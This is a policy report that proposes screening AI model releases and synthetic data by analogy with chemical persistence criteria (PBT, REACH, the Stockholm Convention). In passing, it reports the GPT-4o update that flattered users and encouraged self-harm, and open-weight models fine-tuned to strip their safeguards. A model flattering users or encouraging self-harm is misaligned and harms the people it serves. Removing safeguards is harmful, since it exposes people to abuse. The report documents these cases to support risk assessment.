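# Screening AI models and synthetic data for persistence and uncontrolled spread before release

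## What is released, and why chemicals are the comparison

Some chemicals stay in soil, water and living bodies for so long that nobody can clean them up once they have dispersed. Regulators therefore try to identify them early by asking whether a substance is persistent (it resists breakdown), bioaccumulative (it builds up in organisms) and toxic, a combination known as PBT. The law sets numerical limits for each property. The best-known long-lived pollutants are PFAS, or "forever chemicals", a family of synthetic compounds that manufacturers put into raincoats and food packaging and that people now carry in their blood.

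Some AI releases, like some chemical releases, cannot be reversed. When a company publishes a trained model's file, anyone can copy, alter and share it, and the company cannot recall the copies. Because of this similarity, the criteria used for chemicals might also be used to screen model files before release.

### Weights, fine-tunes and synthetic data

"AI artifact" is a working label, not a legal term, for any file that people can copy and reuse to run or train AI. There are three main kinds.

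A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model does with an input. A large model has many billions of them. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b, and anyone with suitable hardware can now run it without further contact with OpenAI. This is an open-weight release, which usually includes less than an open-source one. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. An outsider who wants to know what went into the model generally has to ask its developer.

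A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data. The original model was expensive to train (hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading ones), but it has already learned language and general knowledge, so the further training can be short and cheap. In 2023, Stanford University researchers made an early example, Alpaca, by training Meta's LLaMA model to follow written instructions.

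The data for that training is an example of the third kind of artifact, synthetic data, meaning text, images or other material that a model generated. The Stanford team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers, and published them as a file that others could download and train on.

Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Alpaca got its starting weights from Meta's model and much of its manner of answering from OpenAI's. OpenAI's model never left the company's servers, but some of its behaviour was passed on through a fairly small text file. Screening only published weights would have missed this.

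People can also make new models with little or no training. In merging, they combine the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tunes of the same parent. The simplest merge averages the weights number by number, so merging models with weights *A* and *B* gives a model with weights (*A* + *B*)/2. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. An adapter is a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves without changing the original weights. A model made from another model's weights in any of these ways is a derivative.

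Derivative models serve very different purposes. Bengio and colleagues mention models that developers have adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to switch off safeguards. It also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Other people made these harmful versions from parent models that the original developers had published.

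### What a developer can still do after release

A developer's control over a model depends on what it releases. Bengio and colleagues place the options on a scale from closed to open. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. People can use the next group through an application, like the image generator Midjourney v7, or by sending requests from their own software, like Anthropic's Claude 4. GPT-5 is more open because OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune it. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, even when customers pay to adjust them. Users can download the weights of still more open models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run them on their own computers.

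Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025: an April update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosted itself, and gpt-oss-120b, which people can download. Outside evaluators found that the updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not have fixed the same fault in gpt-oss-120b this way, because users have their own copies. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, at more than 3 million a month, and they know of no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing copies they already have.

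Bengio and colleagues write that once the public can download a model's weights, there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the existing copies. Hosting sites can delete the model, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the publisher of an open model can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. Meanwhile, products built on the old version keep its flaws. A developer can also release a filter for harmful requests alongside the weights, but users can leave it off.

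Open release can still be justified. The freedom to copy and modify a model lets a hospital use it while keeping patient records on its own machines, and lets a poorly funded laboratory study a model it could never have trained. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Any screen would have to weigh these benefits against the loss of control, much as chemical regulators weigh industry's good reasons for wanting a substance against its hazards.

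A screen before release would also have gaps. It would not prevent theft, which could put a closed model's weights into circulation without any decision to publish them. (Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.) Synthetic data leaves a larger gap. A dataset like Alpaca's has a publisher and a publication date, so a regulator could in principle examine it first, but most synthetic text has neither. People post it on websites one page at a time, and developers later collect it along with other training data from the internet. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues judge existing methods for detecting and removing such text to be not very effective. Withdrawing a hosted model does not remove the text its users have already saved or posted.

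### Earlier comparisons with lasting pollutants

Several writers have compared AI to a contaminant. They chose different contaminants because they had different worries, and only some of those worries are about released files that cannot be recalled.

In August 2020 the law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared machine learning to asbestos. He told the website Gizmodo that machine learning was becoming pervasive inside other products because it seemed to work so well, and that it would be hard to account for, let alone remove (Berkman Klein Center, *Are We Already Living in a Tech Dystopia?*, 2020). That November he applied the comparison to medicine. The Berkman Klein Center (2020), which he directed at the time, summarised his warning as one about widespread harm that is not apparent at first. He used the comparison again in an interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023),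 giving the example of an airline's online chat agent, where a customer cannot tell what mixture of human and language model is answering.

Zittrain is concerned about hidden installation. Asbestos mostly stays where builders put it, but it is hard to find and remove later. A hosted model can cause the same problem if thousands of companies have built it into their services, even though its developer could quickly switch it off. The asbestos comparison therefore bears on dependence and the difficulty of removal, and has little to do with copying. Zittrain also drew no conclusion about open release from it. Asked in the same interview about companies that had stopped publishing their models, he described the dangers of giving everyone a powerful technology and of leaving it with a few, and said he was bemused by people who found the answer obvious.

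Writers have compared synthetic data to plastic and steel. In *Digital plastic*, a blog essay from October 2023, Furze imagined a future archaeologist digging through the layers of the internet and finding, from the early 2020s on, a stratum of mass-produced material that hardly degrades. He extended the comparison to microplastics because language models break text into small pieces before they train on it, so fragments of synthetic writing end up inside later models. Furze acknowledged that he might be stretching the analogy. He recommended media literacy and more selective reading and posting, but did not propose a test for what people may release.

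Burden and colleagues compare human writing from before 2022, when generative tools became widely available, to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Makers of sensitive nuclear and medical instruments prized this steel because later steel carried traces of fallout. The worry for AI developers is model collapse, a gradual loss of quality in models that train on the output of earlier models. Burden and colleagues illustrate it with a population in which 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people will miss the red hats entirely about 82% of the time. If a model trained on such a sample then fills the internet with blue hats, and the share of red falls to 0.5%, the next sample of 20 will miss them about 90% of the time, and after enough rounds the red hats will disappear.

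Burden and colleagues use the comparison with radioactive fallout to argue about competition. Companies that collected their data before 2022 hold a clean stock that newcomers can no longer gather, and Burden and colleagues want the law to open up access to it. The comparison is useful for a release screen because both kinds of contamination can come from many sources at once and reach people who never dealt with any of them. It fits less well on persistence, since fallout decays at a known rate and copied text does not.

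PFAS entered the discussion of AI as an example of acting too late. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, devoted a podcast episode to Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought PFAS manufacturers for nearly three decades, and presented the case as a warning to deal with harm before it becomes permanent. The fullest treatment is a 2026 essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, which opens with DuPont. Around 1961, the company's toxicologists noticed that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. DuPont suppressed the evidence, and the compounds were already widespread by the time public research caught up.

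The essay, though, is mainly about how American agencies learned to argue about such harms. Until the late 1960s they had concentrated on acute poisoning. Then instruments improved enough to detect substances at parts per billion, evidence of slow harm from low doses began to accumulate, and different agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies. In response, the National Research Council published a report in 1983, known as the Red Book, that divided risk assessment into four steps: identify the hazard, work out how harm varies with dose, estimate how much exposure people have, and combine the results into a statement of risk. It also separated risk assessment from risk management, the decision about what to do. Any screen of AI artifacts should keep the same separation, because finding that a model will stay in circulation for many years is a measurement, while deciding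 whether to permit its release anyway is a political choice that should not be hidden inside the measurement.

The Red Book did not end the disputes, because somebody still has to choose what to assume where data are missing. The essayist gives the example of radiation. Under the standard model, any dose adds cancer risk in proportion to its size; under a threshold model, a small enough dose adds none. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the standard model, and the essayist points out that the order was not based on new epidemiological data. Changing an assumption can loosen a rule without anyone having to defend the looser rule. An AI screen could be loosened in the same way, for instance by changing the assumptions about the people who modify a model after release.

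The essayist acknowledges two limits to the analogy. First, the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, while AI models keep multiplying and a small change can alter how safe a model is. Second, restricting systems that produce text and images raises questions of free expression that restricting industrial chemicals does not. The first limit is perhaps a little overstated, since PFAS alone number in the thousands and chemical regulators have long had to judge untested compounds from data on their close relatives. But molecular structure gives chemists reason to expect related compounds to behave alike, whereas a test of an AI model may be a poor guide to a version fine-tuned specifically to remove its safeguards. The free expression problem is most serious for synthetic data, because the material a regulator would withhold may be ordinary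 prose.

### The question for a screen

None of these writers proposes a test that a file must pass before publication. A literature search found no regulator that applies the PBT criteria to AI, and no worked scheme for doing so. Anyone who wants such a screen has to build it from chemical rules and from measurements that researchers have taken of AI models, mostly for other purposes.

The question is whether a regulator can measure, before release, how long an AI artifact will last, how far it will spread and what it will pass on. How long it lasts corresponds to a chemical's persistence. How far it spreads corresponds to long-range transport, the movement of a substance to places far from where it was released. The closest match to bioaccumulation is the passing on of traits (measurable behaviours, capabilities or flaws) from earlier models to later ones. Toxicity corresponds to how much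 harm the artifact can do.

A model's persistence is hard to predict before release. A laboratory can put a new compound in water or soil and time its breakdown, and the result helps estimate how long it will last outdoors because the molecule is the same in both places. No such experiment can show how long people will keep copying a model, because that depends on how useful they find it and on what rival developers publish later, neither of which is a property of the file.

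## How regulators decide that a chemical is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic

Laboratories report how fast a compound breaks down as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the compound to disappear. A compound with a half-life of 10 days falls to a quarter of its starting amount after 20 days and to about a thousandth after 100. The half-life also determines how much of a compound builds up while people keep releasing it.

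### Half-life and build-up

Suppose that people release *E* units of a substance every day, and that natural processes remove a fixed fraction *k* of the stock *S* per day. The stock then changes at the rate d*S*/d*t* = *E* − *kS*, and it stops growing when daily losses equal daily releases, at *S* = *E*/*k*. Since half of any quantity disappears in one half-life *h*, *k* equals ln 2/*h*, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The stock therefore settles at

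*S* = *E* × *h* / ln 2

If releases are 100 units a day and the half-life is 2 days, the stock settles at about 289 units. With the same releases and a half-life of 2,000 days (five and a half years), it settles at about 289,000 units.

The long-lived substance also takes much longer to build up to its final level. Any stock reaches half its final level after one half-life and 90% after about 3.3 half-lives. The short-lived substance reaches 90% in a week, and the long-lived one in 18 years. After the first year, a monitoring team would find about 34,000 units of the long-lived substance, only 12% of the eventual stock, and might think the problem was small. If releases stopped once the stock had settled, 88% of it would still be there a year later.

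This is textbook arithmetic, not a legal test, and it assumes steady releases into one well-mixed medium, but it explains why regulators treat long-lived chemicals separately. In *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals*, the Stockholm University chemist McLachlan (2018) accepts that persistence raises concentrations but thinks another reason matters more. Scientists almost never know all of a chemical's harmful effects when it goes on sale, so society needs to be able to end the exposure if it discovers another one later, and persistence is a rough measure of whether it can.

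A conventional risk assessment compares the probable exposure of people or wildlife with a level that seems safe. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which helps to run the EU's chemicals law, considers this unreliable for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2017), a draft handbook for companies, says that current methods cannot establish a "safe" environmental concentration for these chemicals with enough confidence. Exposure is usually low and lasts for years, and the animals at the top of the food chain live a long time, so harm may go unnoticed until the chemical is widespread. The handbook also mentions newer methods that might reduce the uncertainty.

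### The numerical limits

Two sets of criteria have been especially influential. One is in Annex XIII of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the EU's main chemicals law, usually called REACH. The other is in Annex D of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty adopted in 2001 to control long-lived pollutants worldwide. That annex, *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, sets out what a government must show when it proposes a chemical for control.

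| Property | REACH: PBT | REACH: vPvB (very persistent, very bioaccumulative) | Stockholm Convention, Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 60 days in sea water, or over 40 in fresh or estuarine water | Over 60 days | Over two months |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 180 days in marine sediment, or over 120 in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 180 days | Over six months |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days | Over six months |
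| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration factor over 2,000 | Bioconcentration factor over 5,000 | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor over 5,000; without such data, log Kow over 5 |
| Toxicity | Long-term effects on aquatic life at very low concentrations (limit of 0.01 mg per litre), or an official classification for certain serious health hazards | No requirement | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data showing the potential for it |
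| Long-range transport | No requirement | No requirement | Evidence that the chemical reaches, or could reach, distant places; half-life in air over two days if it travels mainly by air |

A substance counts as persistent if it has a long half-life in water, sediment or soil, but it must also meet the other criteria in its column. Annex D is more flexible than the table suggests, because a government can argue that a chemical is "otherwise sufficiently persistent", or use measurements in wildlife as evidence of bioaccumulation when the bioconcentration factor is too low.

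The bioconcentration factor is the concentration of a chemical in an organism divided by the concentration in the water around it. If the water holds 1 microgram per litre and the factor is 2,000, a fish ends up with about 2,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Log Kow is a cheaper substitute. Chemists measure or calculate how a substance divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. A log Kow of 5 means that the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times the concentration in water.

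Bioaccumulation became a criterion because of what scientists were finding in the 1990s. McLachlan recalls that they were worried about pollutants reaching potentially toxic levels in seals, whales and other top predators, and in the people who eat marine mammals. The numerical limit in REACH covers only what aquatic animals absorb from water and leaves out biomagnification, the increase in concentration as one animal eats another. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, objected that the limit misses substances that build up in mammals through their food but not in fish. A 2011 amendment led to a broader use of evidence, and assessors can now consider data on food chains and on human blood, milk and fat, although the only numerical limit is still the one based on fish.

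A substance counts as toxic if long-term tests on aquatic organisms give a result below 0.01 milligrams per litre. The result is either the highest concentration with no observed effect or the concentration that produces a 10% effect. A substance also counts as toxic if regulators have classified it as causing cancer, genetic damage, reproductive harm or damage to particular organs after repeated exposure. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) copied the PBT and vPvB limits into the EU's law on hazard labels and added serious hormone disruption to the effects that make a substance count as toxic.

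Regulators can classify a chemical as vPvB without proof that it is toxic. ECHA reasons that such a chemical may reach high and unpredictable levels in people or wildlife over many years, so laboratory tests that find no toxicity offer limited reassurance. Some scientists would also drop the bioaccumulation requirement and regulate highly persistent chemicals on persistence alone, which they call the P-sufficient approach.

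The Stockholm criteria include long-range transport because the treaty is global. A pollutant that stays near its factory is a matter for one government, but one that drifts to the Arctic affects people who had no say in its use. REACH has no separate limit for long-range transport, which the Umweltbundesamt criticised.

A chemical does not suddenly become dangerous when it crosses one of these limits. By the stock formula, a half-life of 61 days leads to a stock only about 3% larger than a half-life of 59 days does. A chemical with a half-life of 50 days in river water, and no longer than that in sediment or soil, is persistent under REACH but misses the Convention's numerical limit. Regulators need limits so that companies know what to expect and similar chemicals get similar treatment. An AI screen would need similar limits, and its designers would have to defend them as policy choices.

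### From cheap indicators to a decision

Measuring a half-life in sediment or running a feeding study on fish takes time and money and sometimes kills animals, so assessors begin with simpler evidence. For persistence, they use short tests of whether microbes readily break the substance down, or computer models that predict breakdown from molecular structure. Log Kow gives a first indication of bioaccumulation, and short-term tests on aquatic life give a first indication of toxicity.

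The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy *Category for Persistent, Bioaccumulative, and Toxic New Chemical Substances* (1999) describes using a program to estimate a chemical's half-life in water from its molecular structure. Reviewers then assumed that the half-life in soil was about the same, and that the half-life in sediment was three to four times longer. They could also predict the bioconcentration factor from log Kow. These estimates are rough, but they let EPA sort new chemicals without waiting for years of field measurements.

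According to ECHA's handbook, such indicators cannot replace the legal limits, because most of them do not produce a half-life or a bioconcentration factor. They help a company decide whether it needs better data. If nothing suggests persistence or bioaccumulation, the company can stop there. A short-term test that finds severe toxicity below 0.01 milligrams per litre is enough to establish that a substance is toxic, but a mild result cannot show that it is safe over the long term.

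If the first results raise concern, the company moves on to tests that simulate breakdown in surface water, soil or sediment, studies of uptake in fish, and long-term toxicity tests. The order can change to suit the substance. Pigment makers complained to EPA that their products were "persistent by design", since paint has to keep its color to be useful. EPA replied that durability alone does not make a chemical PBT, and that tests of such products should start with bioaccumulation and toxicity because testing persistence first would be counterproductive. The same reasoning would apply to a model file, since copying does not degrade it.

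Assessors then compare all the information they have with the criteria, which regulators call a weight-of-evidence assessment. Monitoring data, computer predictions, animal studies and medical reports can all count, and better studies count for more. Assessors can also use read-across, which means judging an untested substance from data on closely related ones. ECHA's *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* (2023) includes the case of BCPS, an industrial chemical with a log Kow of 3.9. Computer models predicted that it had little potential to accumulate in fish, yet the EU identified it as vPvB in 2023 after a fuller assessment. A regulator that relied on log Kow and the computer predictions would probably have missed it.

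The assessment also covers a substance's impurities and what the substance turns into. Under REACH, a chemical that breaks down quickly can still cause concern if one of its breakdown products is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT). Under the EU's labelling rules, a whole mixture is classified as PBT if a PBT component makes up 0.1% of its weight. An AI screen that followed the same principle would have to consider the versions others are likely to make from a model, as well as the file its developer submits.

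A company making this comparison under REACH must conclude either that the substance meets the criteria or that it does not. If it lacks the evidence to decide, it must gather more. If it concludes that the substance is PBT or vPvB, it must identify where emissions could occur, reduce them as far as possible on its own site and recommend similar measures to its customers. Authorities may also restrict the substance or require permission to use it.

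The Stockholm Convention separates screening and risk assessment from decisions about control. A committee first checks a government's proposal against the screening criteria in Annex D. If the chemical passes, the committee prepares a risk profile, which considers whether long-range transport is likely to lead to significant harm to health or the environment. Governments decide on controls only after these stages, and they can ban the chemical, restrict it or act against its unintended production. A chemical can therefore meet every screening criterion and still not be controlled, because the risk profile doesn't justify it. The American Red Book similarly separates risk assessment from risk management.

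### Who has to supply the evidence

Under REACH, any company that makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of a substance a year must, with some exemptions, carry out the PBT assessment and pay for further tests if the first results look worrying. It can avoid those tests if it handles the substance as if it were PBT or vPvB and meets set conditions on exposure. A company therefore cannot reduce its duties by failing to investigate a warning sign.

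In the United States, a company that wants to make or import a new chemical must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days in advance. EPA expects the notice to cover the chemical's structure, production volume, intended use, likely releases and human exposure, along with "existing available test data" on its effects. The company must submit what it knows or can reasonably find out, but it does not have to run a standard set of new tests before filing. EPA staff fill many of the gaps with models and may use default values where a notice lacks information.

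Until 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if EPA had taken no action by the end of the review period. Congress then changed the law. As EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains, the agency must now reach a decision on every notice before manufacture begins. It has 90 days, which it can extend to 180. If it misses the deadline, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the decision before starting production.

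EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists five possible findings. EPA can find that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that it may present one, that there is too little information to judge, or that production and exposure will be substantial. Each of these four findings requires EPA to act, and for the last three it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical and may require testing. The company can go ahead without such measures only if EPA makes the fifth finding, that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk.

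Some chemicals qualify for a shorter review, including those a company makes in quantities of no more than 10,000 kilograms a year. Since January 2025, all PFAS and certain PBT chemicals have been ineligible for the shorter review. The change fits the stock formula, because a small annual release of a very long-lived substance can eventually add up to more than a large annual release of one that breaks down in days.

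Under an AI rule like the American notice, developers would submit the evaluations they had already chosen to run. A rule closer to REACH would require them to run more when an early result looked bad. Either rule could prevent release while a question remained open, provided that the regulator's silence did not count as approval.

### Canada's sorting of 23,000 substances

Reviewing new chemicals does nothing about those already in use. Since 1994, Canada has screened new substances before allowing their use, but thousands were already on the market by then, and government scientists had never examined many of them. A 1999 law gave the government seven years to sort the whole list of existing substances.

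According to the Government of Canada's *Categorization of chemical substances*, the list held about 23,000 substances in use between 1984 and 1986. Scientists finished sorting them in September 2006, making Canada the first country to do this. Most other industrialised countries doing similar work looked only at chemicals used on a very large scale.

Canada selected more substances than the PBT criteria would have. Under its environmental criteria, a toxic substance only had to be persistent or bioaccumulative, not both. Health officials also picked out the substances that people were most likely to encounter. The Government of Canada's *Categorizing substances on the domestic substances list* explains that this is because a short-lived chemical may harm people as much as a persistent one if they use it all the time.

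The sorting left 4,363 substances for closer study, about 19% of the list. The government assessed most of them in three phases between 2006 and 2021. The Government of Canada's *Case study of Canada’s Chemicals Management Plan* reports that about 500 met the legal definition of toxic and that the government took more than 200 actions to control them. So roughly one in nine of the priority substances, or 2% of the original list, needed control. The programme received 1.6 billion Canadian dollars over those 15 years and employed 434 people in its third phase, though the money also paid for monitoring, research, enforcement and reviews of new chemicals.

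Canada's experience shows that a government can sort a very large catalogue of chemicals with incomplete data and concentrate its detailed work on a fifth of them. It is weaker evidence that the sorting was accurate. The 500 confirmed cases came from the substances that scientists had singled out for study, and the government did not examine the other 19,000 as closely, so these totals don't show how many harmful chemicals the sorting missed.

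### Chemicals that the criteria misjudge

McLachlan argues that the Stockholm criteria work well for the pollutants their drafters had in mind in the 1990s, which were mostly chlorinated compounds that evaporate slowly, travel through the air and collect in the fat of aquatic animals. The criteria can fail for chemicals that behave differently, and he gives an example of one they wrongly flag and one they miss.

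The first is a group of PFAS called perfluorinated alkyl acids. They are extremely persistent in water and travel long distances, and some have a range of harmful effects, but they do not accumulate in fish to the degree that Annex D specifies. The committee acknowledged in its own documents that the bioconcentration factors of two of them, PFOS and PFOA, were too low. Supporters of control instead cited levels in air-breathing animals, such as marine mammals. This argument succeeded for PFOS. The results for PFOA varied more, and some studies found no increase up the food chain, but the committee still concluded that it was bioaccumulative.

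McLachlan calls such chemicals false negatives, because strict use of the criteria would clear them even though they are a global threat. He thinks the bioaccumulation criterion is at fault. People can take in PFOA mainly through drinking water, in which case its concentration in fish is irrelevant. A chemical that the body excretes quickly can also do harm if people swallow more of it every day. Stretching the definition of bioaccumulation was enough for PFOS and PFOA, but he believes regulators would have to waive the criterion altogether for some other chemicals.

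The EU has since created a category for persistent chemicals that stay in water. The European Commission's 2023 regulation defines substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT), or very persistent and very mobile (vPvM), using the same half-life limits as before. Mobility depends on log Koc, the logarithm of the ratio between a chemical's concentration in the organic carbon in soil and its concentration in water. A substance is mobile if its log Koc is below 3, which means the concentration in organic carbon is less than 1,000 times the concentration in water. It is very mobile if its log Koc is below 2, which means the ratio is less than 100.

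Bioaccumulative and mobile chemicals behave in nearly opposite ways. A bioaccumulative chemical tends to move from water into living tissue, while a mobile one stays dissolved, seeps through soil and reaches groundwater. The Commission notes that even the most advanced drinking water treatment may fail to remove some mobile substances. Companies have had to apply the new categories to new single substances since May 2025, and to those already on the market since 1 November 2026, more than two decades after governments adopted the Stockholm Convention.

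McLachlan's example of a false positive is D4, a silicone compound used in personal care products and in making other silicones. It formally meets all four Stockholm criteria. Its half-life in sediment is between 242 and 365 days, its bioconcentration factor in fish is 12,400, and it harms fish and water fleas at concentrations above about 5 micrograms per litre. Researchers have also found that winter levels of D4 in the air of Svalbard, in the Arctic, are similar to those in southern Sweden.

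A global computer model by Xu and Wania, whose results McLachlan reports, gives a very different impression. They simulated releasing one million kilograms per year each of D4 and PCB 180, a classic long-lived pollutant, into the air. After 30 years, about half a kilogram of D4 had accumulated in the Arctic, compared with about 200,000 kilograms of PCB 180, or about 400,000 times as much.

The half-lives in the model account for part of this gap.

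| Medium | D4 | PCB 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 10 days | 108 days |
| Water | 4 days | 6 years |
| Sediment | 1 year | 19 years |
| Soil | 5 days | 114 years |

D4 lasts a long time only in sediment, and hardly any of it gets there. It is very volatile, so most of it stays in the air and breaks down on the way north. The little that enters the water breaks down within days. The stock formula is only useful with a half-life from the place where the chemical actually goes. For releases of a million kilograms a year, it predicts a worldwide stock of about 1.4 million kilograms with the half-life in sediment, but about 41,000 kilograms with the half-life in air.

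The other criteria have the same weakness. D4 travels through the air, but it builds up in fish and not in mammals, and its known toxic effects are on aquatic life. The harmful concentration is around a tenth of the most that water can dissolve, and McLachlan doubts that a remote lake or sea could ever reach it through the air. D4 exposure also seems fairly easy to reverse. When Xu and Wania stopped all releases after 40 years, the amount in the global environment fell about 300-fold in six months. (McLachlan discloses that he has received research funding from Unilever and from silicone industry bodies, as well as from public agencies. The half-lives and the model results are open for others to check.)

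Reviewers screening an AI model could make the same kind of mistake. One version of the model might remain in an archive for decades, a smaller version might spread widely, and a third, modified version might be dangerous. Combining these findings would overstate the hazard unless the dangerous version also lasted and spread.

McLachlan considers false negatives more serious than false positives under the Convention, because a chemical wrongly rejected at the first stage may never reach the second. The committee can correct false positives when it prepares the risk profile, though they still take up its time and leave manufacturers uncertain. To reduce both errors, he proposes relying less on the separate criteria and more on comparing the exposure expected in remote places with the level that causes harm. Under Annex D, governments should already provide this comparison where possible, and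 models could supply the exposure estimates.

A later study suggests that the problem extends well beyond a few unusual compounds. Breivik, McLachlan and Wania (2023), in *Added value of the emissions fractions approach*, modelled 12,615 chemicals in large-scale production. They first used the standard method, which combines a chemical's overall persistence with a measure of how far it travels or how much of it settles in remote areas. This flagged 1,205 or 1,273 chemicals, depending on the measure, or about 10% of the total. They then directly estimated the share of each chemical's emissions that would accumulate in remote soil and water, which flagged 2,980 chemicals, or 24%. For both methods, they set the threshold at the lowest value among 14 pollutants already known to be a problem.

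The calculation leaves out toxicity and the quantities that people release, so the larger number does not mean that 2,980 chemicals are harmful. It shows that a chemical can accumulate far from its source without meeting the persistence threshold, and Breivik and colleagues warn that simple half-life limits may remove such chemicals from consideration too early. McLachlan co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check on his argument. The study also excluded chemicals that split into ions in water, so it did not test the new method on acids such as PFOA.

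## Persistence: how long a released model stays available and in use

A chemical's half-life measures a change in the substance itself, but a copy of a model's weights made ten years from now will contain the same numbers. Disk failures and outdated software do little to limit how long a model lasts if people want to keep it. Trišović (2026) points out in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* that researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely with widely used tools. A model's half-life must therefore measure something outside the file, such as the number of copies or users.

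### What could have a half-life

After a model is released, its copies can all disappear or become harder to obtain, people can use it less, and it can become less useful compared with newer models. No regulator has defined a measure for any of these four changes. Trišović devised the measure of use in the table below, and the other three measures are new.

| What can decline | Measure | What makes it decline |
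|---|---|---|
| Survival | Time until the last working copy disappears | Holders delete their copies |
| Ease of obtaining a copy | Time a newcomer needs to find and download a working copy through an ordinary search | Hosting sites remove the file |
| Use | Length of time for which use stays above half its peak | Users switch to something else |
| Relative usefulness | Time until a newer model, just as easy to obtain and no dearer to run, does the same work better | Developers release better models |

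Released models are least like chemicals in how they survive. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a copy, that each copy has a 50% chance of being deleted every year, and that nobody makes new ones. The number of copies then has a half-life of one year. The chance that all of them are gone after *t* years is (1 − 0.5ᵗ)¹⁰⁰⁰, which reaches 50% only after about ten and a half years. Starting with a million copies adds another ten years. After ten half-lives, a pollutant falls to about a thousandth of its original amount, and its effects generally shrink with it, but the last copy of a model can still do everything the first could, and its owner can post it again.

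A new law or a scare could lead many holders to delete a model at the same time, so their decisions are not independent. But holders also make new copies, which the calculation leaves out. For a model with thousands of downloads, a reviewer can reasonably assume that some copy will survive, and can concentrate on the other three measures.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its removal

The measures can differ widely for the same model. In late August 2024, Runway's image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), it was the site's most popular image generator, with more than 6 million downloads in the previous month. AI safety experts writing for the magazine had asked Hugging Face why it hosted a model whose training data included images of child sexual abuse. Hugging Face said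 it had not taken the model down, and Runway did not reply, so it is unclear who removed it or why.

The removal made the model harder to obtain only briefly. A community group had posted a copy on Hugging Face by 7 September, and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, was still offering the model when the original page disappeared. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user who could not open the original page asked for help, and a reply pointed to a repository with the same content. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face belongs to another mirror, which was still online in August 2026.

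In November 2025 Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads for the community copy. The site's counters normally cover the past month, and if this one did, the copy was getting about two-fifths as many downloads as the original page had 15 months earlier. By then the model was well behind newer ones, and the group that maintains the copy describes its interest as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". A reviewer would have missed these millions of downloads by judging the model obsolete against its successors, or by checking only the official page, which disappeared in August 2024.

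### Withdrawing a hosted model and a downloaded one

OpenAI withdrew a hosted model in about a day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the dates for the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI may still have the faulty weights, but users can no longer reach them.

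Most of OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it liked it. McLachlan worries about this kind of late discovery with chemicals.

Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a host can monitor and limit use after release, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. A developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy.

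Hosting sites have more influence over what newcomers can find. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to depict real people, which users had often made to produce sexual images without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the site cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804, or 15%, were flagged as depicting a real person.

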